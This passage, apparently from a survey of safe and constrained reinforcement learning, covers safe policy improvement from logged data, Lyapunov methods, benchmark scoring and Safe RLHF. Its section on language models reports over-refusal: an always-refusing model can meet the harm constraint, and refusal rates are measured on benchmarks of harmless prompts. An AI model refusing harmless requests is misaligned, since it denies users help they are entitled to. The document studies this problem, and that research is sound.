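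For runs with steps numbered 0 to $H$, their update reserves a margin for error of $2(H+1)\varepsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}$, where $\varepsilon_D$ is the largest expected advantage for these charges. An exact update therefore stays within the limit, whereas CPO's can exceed it. Their bound on lost reward is $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or about $14\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$. This is 100 times smaller than CPO's bound, but $\delta$ here limits the divergence summed over the whole run instead of its average, so the same $\delta$ allows much less change per step.

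In one navigation task, Zhao and colleagues' estimated upper bound on the cost was only about 0.001 above the true value, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. The guarantee applies to an average, so an expected maximum of 0.05 still allows one run in twenty to reach a cost of 1.

### Accepting a new policy from logged data

When experiments are too dangerous or expensive, a designer may have only records of what an existing policy, the baseline, did. Safe policy improvement uses these records to decide whether to replace the baseline. In its strictest form, the designer accepts a candidate only if confidence bounds show that it earns at least as much reward as the baseline and stays within the cost limit, and otherwise keeps the baseline.

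Importance sampling estimates a candidate's cost without running it. It multiplies the cost of each recorded run by the probability that the candidate would choose the same actions, divided by the probability under the baseline. Suppose the van's records come from a baseline that takes the fast route on 10% of trips and the slow route on the rest. It earns 4.6 at a cost of 0.14. The table shows roughly how many recorded trips it takes to establish with 95% confidence that a candidate meets the budget of 0.2, if the estimates happen to be exactly right:

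| Trips on the fast route | Reward | Cost | Recorded trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.9 | 0.16 | 280 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 0.18 | 1,600 |
| 24% | 5.44 | 0.196 | 53,000 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 0.2 | No number is enough |

The amount of data needed rises steeply as the candidate policy approaches the safe optimum, because the test has to detect an ever smaller safety margin. Longer runs increase it further, because the method multiplies the probability ratios of all the steps. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 200 steps gives one run a weight of about 190 million.

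*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) applies this kind of test only to costs. The algorithm trains a candidate on part of the data and uses the rest to compute upper confidence bounds on the candidate's costs. If every bound is below its threshold, the algorithm accepts the candidate. It doesn't check the reward, so the new policy may earn less than the old one. The algorithm can also test a series of candidates on the same data until one passes. The proof doesn't correct for this repeated testing, so the chance of accepting an unsafe policy can exceed the stated error rate.

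In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, Berducci and Grosu's method was slower than ordinary training when the learning rate suited the problem. With a learning rate ten times higher, ordinary training became unstable while their method continued to improve. They leave the distance to the optimal policy to future work.

*SNPL* (2025) handles several objectives and corrects its confidence bounds to account for using data to select candidate policies. It first narrows the set of candidates in a way that depends only weakly on the data. It then returns the candidate with the best estimated value on the main objective among those whose corrected lower bounds all meet the required improvement. If no candidate passes, it returns the baseline.

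Another approach allows changes only where there is enough data. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, require the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline $\pi_b$ on the reward and on every cost, up to an error. In each state they impose the limit

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon,$$

where $e(s,a)$ is the uncertainty about an action. The less data there is on an action, the less its probability can change.

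With high probability, no objective gets worse by more than $\epsilon v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $v_{\max}$ is the highest possible total reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the smallest $\epsilon$ used in the grid-world tests, 0.01, permits a loss of 100, which is the most any policy could earn. In those tests, the method did worse than the baseline on some objective in fewer than 10% of trials when $\epsilon$ was small enough.

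A policy that matches an unsafe baseline may itself be unsafe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore adds a shield computed from the data. The designer must specify the unsafe states and which transitions are possible. The method puts a confidence interval around each transition probability. It blocks an action if, in the worst case within these intervals, even the safest continuation would fail with probability $\theta$ or more.

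The shield does not account for risks that the agent has already taken. If the agent could act safely after each action, a shield with $\theta=0.2$ may allow an action with a 10% risk of failure at each of ten steps, for a total risk of 65%.

Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times. In the largest problem, a maze with two ghosts, the worst 1% of shielded policies performed better on average than the average unshielded policy. On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded methods learned from small datasets to avoid the holes but never reached the goal, so they earned almost nothing. The shield made these policies safer but could not make up for the datasets' lack of information about how to earn a reward.

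### What Lyapunov functions guarantee

Chow and colleagues build a whole set of safe policies around a safe baseline. They assign each state an allowance $L(s)$ for the cost still to come. The allowance in the starting state $s_0$ is at most $b$, and terminal states have an allowance of zero. A policy belongs to the set if, in every other state,

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)L(s')\Big]\le L(s).$$

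The expected sum of the immediate cost and the next allowance must not exceed the current allowance. Applying this inequality step by step shows that the total cost is at most $L(s_0)$, so every policy in the set is safe. A function $L$ that satisfies these conditions for the baseline is called a Lyapunov function. The baseline's expected future costs always qualify, and any unused budget can raise the allowances. A simple method spreads the unused budget evenly over the expected length of a run. If the baseline leaves 4 units unused and takes 50 steps on average, each step gets an extra 0.08.

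The set may not contain an optimal policy. Chow and colleagues prove that it does for one choice of $L$ if the baseline is already close enough to an optimal policy. Their condition limits the total variation distance between the two in every state to at most

$$\frac{b-C^{\pi_b}}{2T^2c_{\max}},$$

where $T$ is an upper limit on the length of a run and $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step. In their grid world, with a budget of 5, at most 200 steps and costs of at most 1, this is 0.00006 even for a baseline that costs nothing. In practice, the baseline must therefore choose almost exactly the same actions as the optimal policy.

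Safe policy iteration recomputes the allowances after each update. When the model is known, every new policy is safe and earns at least as much as the one before, but the method is not guaranteed to reach the best safe policy. In grid-world tests, it performed well at every obstacle density.

### How safe improvements can stall

In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent that cannot improve its policy has found the best one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) restates this classic result for exact policy iteration, which switches to the action with the highest advantage in each state. The result does not hold for safe policy iteration.

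In the coin-toss example with a limit of 0.5 on the probability of failure, the risky action earns 10 on the left and 4 on the right. If the baseline takes the risk only on the right, it earns 2 on average and uses the whole budget. The allowances are 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the agent can't take any risk on the left, and it already takes the better action on the right. Every later update therefore returns the same policy, although taking the risk only on the left would be equally safe and earn 5 on average. The method can't reach that policy because it doesn't let the agent move the allowance from one side to the other.

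The choice of cost threshold can have the same effect. Berducci and Grosu's formal definition of a safe update does not allow any cost to increase from the previous policy. A van that starts with the slow route can therefore never use the remaining half of its budget. No policy with a cost of at most 0.1 earns more than 4, so the van's reward gap stays at 1.5 however much data it collects. Satija and colleagues' requirement has the same result if the van must match the slow route on both reward and cost.

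Their data on sepsis treatment show a possible case in practice. From the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients, they estimated a survival score, with 100 for survival and −100 for death before discounting, and a penalty for rarely used treatments:

| Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Their method, maximising survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
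| Their method, weighting both measures equally | 86.8 | 2.5 |

Both learned policies match or beat the clinicians on both measures, so the requirement to match them doesn't explain the difference of about 20 points. The version that optimized only for survival produced a policy with a much lower survival score, probably because equal weighting steered the other version's search towards common treatments, where plentiful data allows larger changes. Satija and colleagues caution that these scores are estimates from past records and that the policies are not ready for use on patients.

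A record of steady improvement cannot reveal a stall, but a dual upper bound on the safe optimum can. In the coin-toss example, a price of 5 per unit of cost gives

$$D(5)=0.5\times5+0.5\times(10-5)+0.5\times0=5.$$

The stalled policy earns 2, so its certified ratio is only 40%. Avoiding the risk on the left accounts for 2.5 of the reward gap of 3, taking the risk on the right accounts for the other 0.5, and unused budget accounts for none of it.

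Computing such a bound from logged data is harder. If the van's records cover only the slow route, the operator cannot rule out that the fast route never breaks a parcel, which would make the safe optimum 10. The operator can show that a new policy is no worse than the slow route, but needs evidence about the fast route to find out how much reward the van is missing.

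## What safe policies earn in benchmark tests

Researchers usually judge safe learning methods by running them on shared test problems and reporting each method's average reward and cost. These figures show which policies stayed within the cost budget and which of those earned the most. They don't show the reward gap, because the highest reward a safe policy can earn on the standard tasks is unknown.

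### How benchmarks score reward and cost

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulated robot tasks that Oh and colleagues later used to test safety filters. The paper divides each policy's reward by the reward of PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores cost, and each policy's cost by the budget of 25 per episode. A policy counts as safe if its cost score is at most 1.

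If PPO always found the best unconstrained policy, no reward score could exceed 1, and the best safe policy would usually score less. In the delivery example, PPO would take the fast route, so the slow route would score 0.40 and the best safe policy 0.55. Ji and colleagues found that adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% on tasks where robots run under a speed limit. The 45% drop combines the reward lost to the constraint with the reward gap.

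PPO can also fall far short of the unconstrained optimum. In PointPush1, where a small robot pushes a box to a series of goals, a method called RCPO scored 5.30 while using 94% of the budget. PPO had no budget limit, so it must have missed policies that earn at least five times as much as the one it found.

To compare software implementations, Ji and colleagues also divide the average reward score by the average cost score. This ratio favours policies that leave budget unused. The slow route scores $0.40/0.5=0.8$ and the best safe policy scores $0.55/1=0.55$, although the best safe policy earns more and is just as safe.

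Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built the DSRL benchmark for learning from logged data. It contains more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 tasks. If $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards on record for a task, a policy that earns $R_\pi$ scores

$$\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}.$$

This measure runs from the lowest recorded reward to the highest, whereas the earlier one runs from the worst safe policy to the best. The highest recorded reward may come from an unsafe or lucky episode, and a safe policy can earn less than the lowest. If the van's records include all three options, the slow route scores 0.40. If they include only waiting and the slow route, the slow route scores 1 and the best safe policy scores 1.375.

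DSRL also divides cost by the budget, but Liu, Guo and colleagues average the result over three budgets, as well as three random seeds and 20 test episodes. *FAWAC* (2024) gives the budgets for one group of robot tasks as 10, 20 and 40. A method with a cost of 15 under each budget would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, for an average of 0.875. The method would count as safe even though it exceeds the smallest budget by 50%.

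### Safe policies with very different rewards

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, tested eight methods on DSRL with one budget per task. They trained each method three times and ran 20 test episodes after each training run. The table shows the reward scores of the safe policies on three tasks, with the share of the budget they used in brackets. The budget was 10 for the two running robots and 5 for the driving task:

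| Method | Ant velocity | Hopper velocity | Driving (MediumSparse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | −1.01 (0%) | Over budget | −0.08 (18%) |
| FISOR | 0.89 (0%) | 0.14 (55%) | 0.42 (22%) |
| FOCAL | 0.81 (0%) | 0.83 (0%) | 0.64 (92%) |
| CDT | 0.98 (91%) | 0.64 (72%) | Over budget |
| LSPC | 0.98 (69%) | 0.73 (45%) | 0.94 (91%) |

On all three tasks, FOCAL, the paper's own method, stayed within the budget, while the other three methods exceeded it.

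CPQ has the lowest reward among the safe results on the ant task. Its score of −1.01 is below that of the worst recorded episode by slightly more than the gap between the worst and best episodes. CPQ and FISOR both had no cost, but FISOR scored 0.89, so even a budget of zero would not explain CPQ's result. Across all nine driving tasks, CPQ averaged −0.06 while using 24% of the budget, and FISOR averaged 0.36 while using 25%.

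CPQ penalises actions that seem unsafe or that rarely appear in the data. Liu, Guo and colleagues trace the erratic results of such methods to errors in the estimated future cost. If the estimate is too high, the agent avoids useful actions, and if it is too low, the agent exceeds its cost budget. CPQ did both in their tests, earning almost no reward on the driving tasks and using more than 12 times the budget on a task where a car has to press buttons.

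On the hopper task, FISOR had the lowest safe reward, although it used more than half the budget. FOCAL scored 0.83 without using any of the budget, so too small a budget does not explain FISOR's low reward.

Some of the differences between methods may come from their aims. FISOR and FOCAL are designed to avoid every violation, which can lower the highest reward a safe policy can earn, whereas the benchmark limits only the average cost. On a task with a swimming robot, FISOR and FOCAL incurred no cost and scored −0.04 and 0.13, while LSPC used 62% of the cost budget and scored 0.62.

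Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report unscaled rewards for five methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a budget of 25. They trained each method with one random seed and tested it with ten others. On six tasks, at least two methods met the budget:

| Task | Lowest safe reward | Its cost | Highest safe reward | Its cost |
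|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 56.06 (P3O) | 0.97 | 96.18 (FCPO) | 13.70 |
| CarGoal | −0.10 (P3O) | 15.74 | 12.15 (CPPOPID) | 24.62 |
| Ant | 2,790 (P3O) | 7.14 | 3,336 (FCPO) | 17.12 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,844 (CPO) | 20.96 | 3,053 (FCPO) | 5.14 |
| Swimmer | 41.26 (CPPOPID) | 23.16 | 147.43 (FCPO) | 19.38 |
| Humanoid | 5,934 (FOCOPS) | 20.44 | 6,620 (FCPO) | 5.92 |

FCPO is again the paper's own method. No method met the budget on PointGoal, and only FCPO met it on CarCircle. The CarCircle results for CPO and P3O are identical to the last digit, so one of them may be a copying error.

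P3O adds a penalty to the objective when a policy exceeds the budget. Sun and colleagues explain that if the penalty is too large, the agent stays away from the limit and misses the high rewards near it. This explanation fits PointCircle, where P3O left 96% of the budget unused, but not HalfCheetah, where CPO used 84% of the budget and earned 40% less than FCPO, which used 21%.

### What a comparison reveals about the reward gap

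The reward of the best safe policy in a table is a lower bound on the safe optimum. Every other safe policy therefore has a gap to the optimum at least as large as the difference between its reward and that policy's. On Swimmer, CPPOPID's gap is at least 106. The paper highlights that FCPO earned 3.7 times as much reward as CPO on this task, but CPO's cost of 26.67 was over the budget. FCPO earned about 3.6 times as much as the best safe alternative.

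Mixing policies can raise the lower bound further. On CarGoal, CPO earned 22.50 at a cost of 30.33. An agent that follows CPO's policy in 63% of episodes and P3O's in the rest has an average cost of 25 and earns about 14.2. That is more than the best single safe policy, CPPOPID's, earns, even though P3O's policy earns nothing by itself.

These bounds are only as accurate as the measurements behind them. CPPOPID's cost on CarGoal was 24.62 with a standard deviation of 36.53. If that describes ten independent episodes, the standard error is about 12, so the true average could easily be over 25. Results also depend on how policies are tested. Sun and colleagues trained randomised policies but tested them with the randomness switched off. Switching it off raised FCPO's reward on PointCircle from about 47 to 96. The tested policy differs from the one the agent followed in training, so its cost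 can differ too.

We learn little from comparing methods when every safe policy they find earns almost nothing. On CarButton1, the only safe policies in Keswani and colleagues' study scored −0.02 and −0.01. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, which used a larger budget and a different reward scale, the only safe ones scored 0.01 and −0.10. Perhaps no safe policy can do well on this task, or perhaps all the methods missed the good ones. A low upper bound on the best safe policy's reward would confirm the first explanation.

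### Language models that refuse harmless requests

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward predicts which responses people prefer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split this feedback in two. One model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$ for helpfulness. Another gives it a cost $c(x,y)$, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The training problem is

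$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le -d,$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. This is a CMDP with one step: the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action and $-d$ is the budget.

Dai and colleagues would prefer to limit the cost of every response, but they limit the average cost because it is easier to train for. Very harmless responses can then offset harmful ones. If 90% of responses have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which meets the limit for any $d$ up to 0.8.

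A model that refuses every request is feasible if its refusals have an average cost of at most $-d$. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal can count as safe and still be unhelpful. Their method does not guarantee helpfulness, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that it has no formal guarantee on harm either. That paper adds a statistical guarantee on harm, but a model that always refuses could also pass its test.

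Over-refusal benchmarks measure part of the lost helpfulness, using harmless requests that sound sensitive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. Another language model labels each response as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of responses labeled as either kind of refusal.

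The refusal rate depends heavily on the prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. In CMDP terms, each benchmark has its own starting distribution, so neither range shows how much helpfulness ordinary users lose. If 1% of a service's requests resembled FalseReject prompts, refusing 45% of them would affect 0.45% of all requests.

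On a hard subset of OR-Bench, a separate classifier, acting as a safety filter, blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier caused about three quarters of the refusals, and retraining the model alone would not recover those answers.

Counting refusals by searching for typical phrases can also mislead. On a wider set of harmless and harmful prompts, this method gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judging the full responses gave 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often begins with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the phrase search undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% compared with 11.5% from judging the full responses.

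### Upper bounds for language models

Unlike a refusal rate, a bound on the reward gap would account for answers that are merely poor. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) proves that a method based on the Lagrangian can find a policy whose reward gap and constraint error shrink with the square root of the parametrisation gap, which measures how far the network is from being able to represent every policy. Halving the bound therefore requires a parametrisation gap one quarter as large. Getting a usable number from this result requires estimating that gap for a real network.

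Duality offers a more direct bound. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that strong duality holds for a version of the Safe RLHF problem and that the dual function has a closed form. Training usually subtracts $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model $\pi_0$, to keep the new model close to it. With a budget $b$, the dual function is then

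$$D(\lambda)=\lambda b+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

For every $\lambda\ge0$, this is an upper bound on the reward minus the divergence penalty for any model that meets the harm limit. A developer can estimate it by sampling responses from the reference model, without training anything.

However, the estimate tends to be too low, because the logarithm of a sample mean is, on average, below the logarithm of the true mean. With one response per prompt, the formula gives the reference model's average penalised reward plus $\lambda b$. Rare but excellent responses dominate the average of the exponential, so a reliable estimate may need a great many samples. The bound also applies to the reward and cost models' scores, which may differ from what people find helpful or harmful.

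### What a fuller report would contain

Reward and cost are easier to interpret alongside the unused budget, the highest reward of any known safe policy and, where someone can compute it, an upper bound on the safe optimum. Here are two such reports, one for the van on the slow route and one for CPPOPID on CarGoal:

| | Van, slow route | CPPOPID on CarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 4 | 12.15 |
| Cost | 0.1 | 24.62 |
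| Unused budget | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Highest known safe reward | 5.5 | 14.2 |
| Upper bound on the safe optimum | 6, from λ = 20 | Unknown |
| Reward gap | Between 1.5 and 2 | At least 2.1 |

CPPOPID has almost no budget left, so it can improve noticeably only by choosing better actions for the same cost. How much it could gain is unknown. The measured costs and rewards on CarGoal also need confidence intervals, because errors in them also affect the 14.2 and the 2.1.

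Computing a valid upper bound is usually impractical for a simulated robot with continuous states. Benchmark designers could add some tasks small enough to solve with the linear program, such as the grid world with two bridges that Paternain and colleagues used. Researchers could then compare each method with the exact safe optimum on those tasks.
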